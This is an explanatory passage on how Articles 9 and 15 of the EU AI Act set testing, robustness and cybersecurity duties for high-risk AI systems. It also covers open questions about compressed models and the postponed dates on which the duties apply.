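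*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes how the European Union's AI Act turns some broad ethical principles into binding requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, such as certain biometric systems and safety components of products. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Where appropriate, their security measures must address both adversarial examples and the poisoning of training data or pre-trained components. The systems must also be as resilient as possible to internal faults, which could include memory errors.

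Article 15 doesn't mention quantization, compilation or tests that combine attacks. It requires providers to state accuracy levels in the instructions for use, but has no equivalent rule for accuracy under attack.

According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, providers must test a high-risk system before placing it on the market or putting it into service, using metrics and thresholds that they set in advance. The article also mentions "possible interaction", but this refers to how the Act's requirements affect one another, not to interactions between attacks.

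Both articles apply to the AI system rather than to the model its developer originally trained. They can reasonably be read as making tests on an uncompressed reference model insufficient unless the provider can show that the results carry over to the product. But this isn't explicit in either article, and a regulator or court could accept less.

These duties don't apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union adopted amendments that postponed them to December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as biometric identification, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. For most high-risk systems already on the market by then, the duties apply only if the design later changes significantly. The amended provision doesn't specify whether quantizing a model again would count as a significant change. The Act also calls for Commission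 guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, which could settle whether providers have to test the compressed version.
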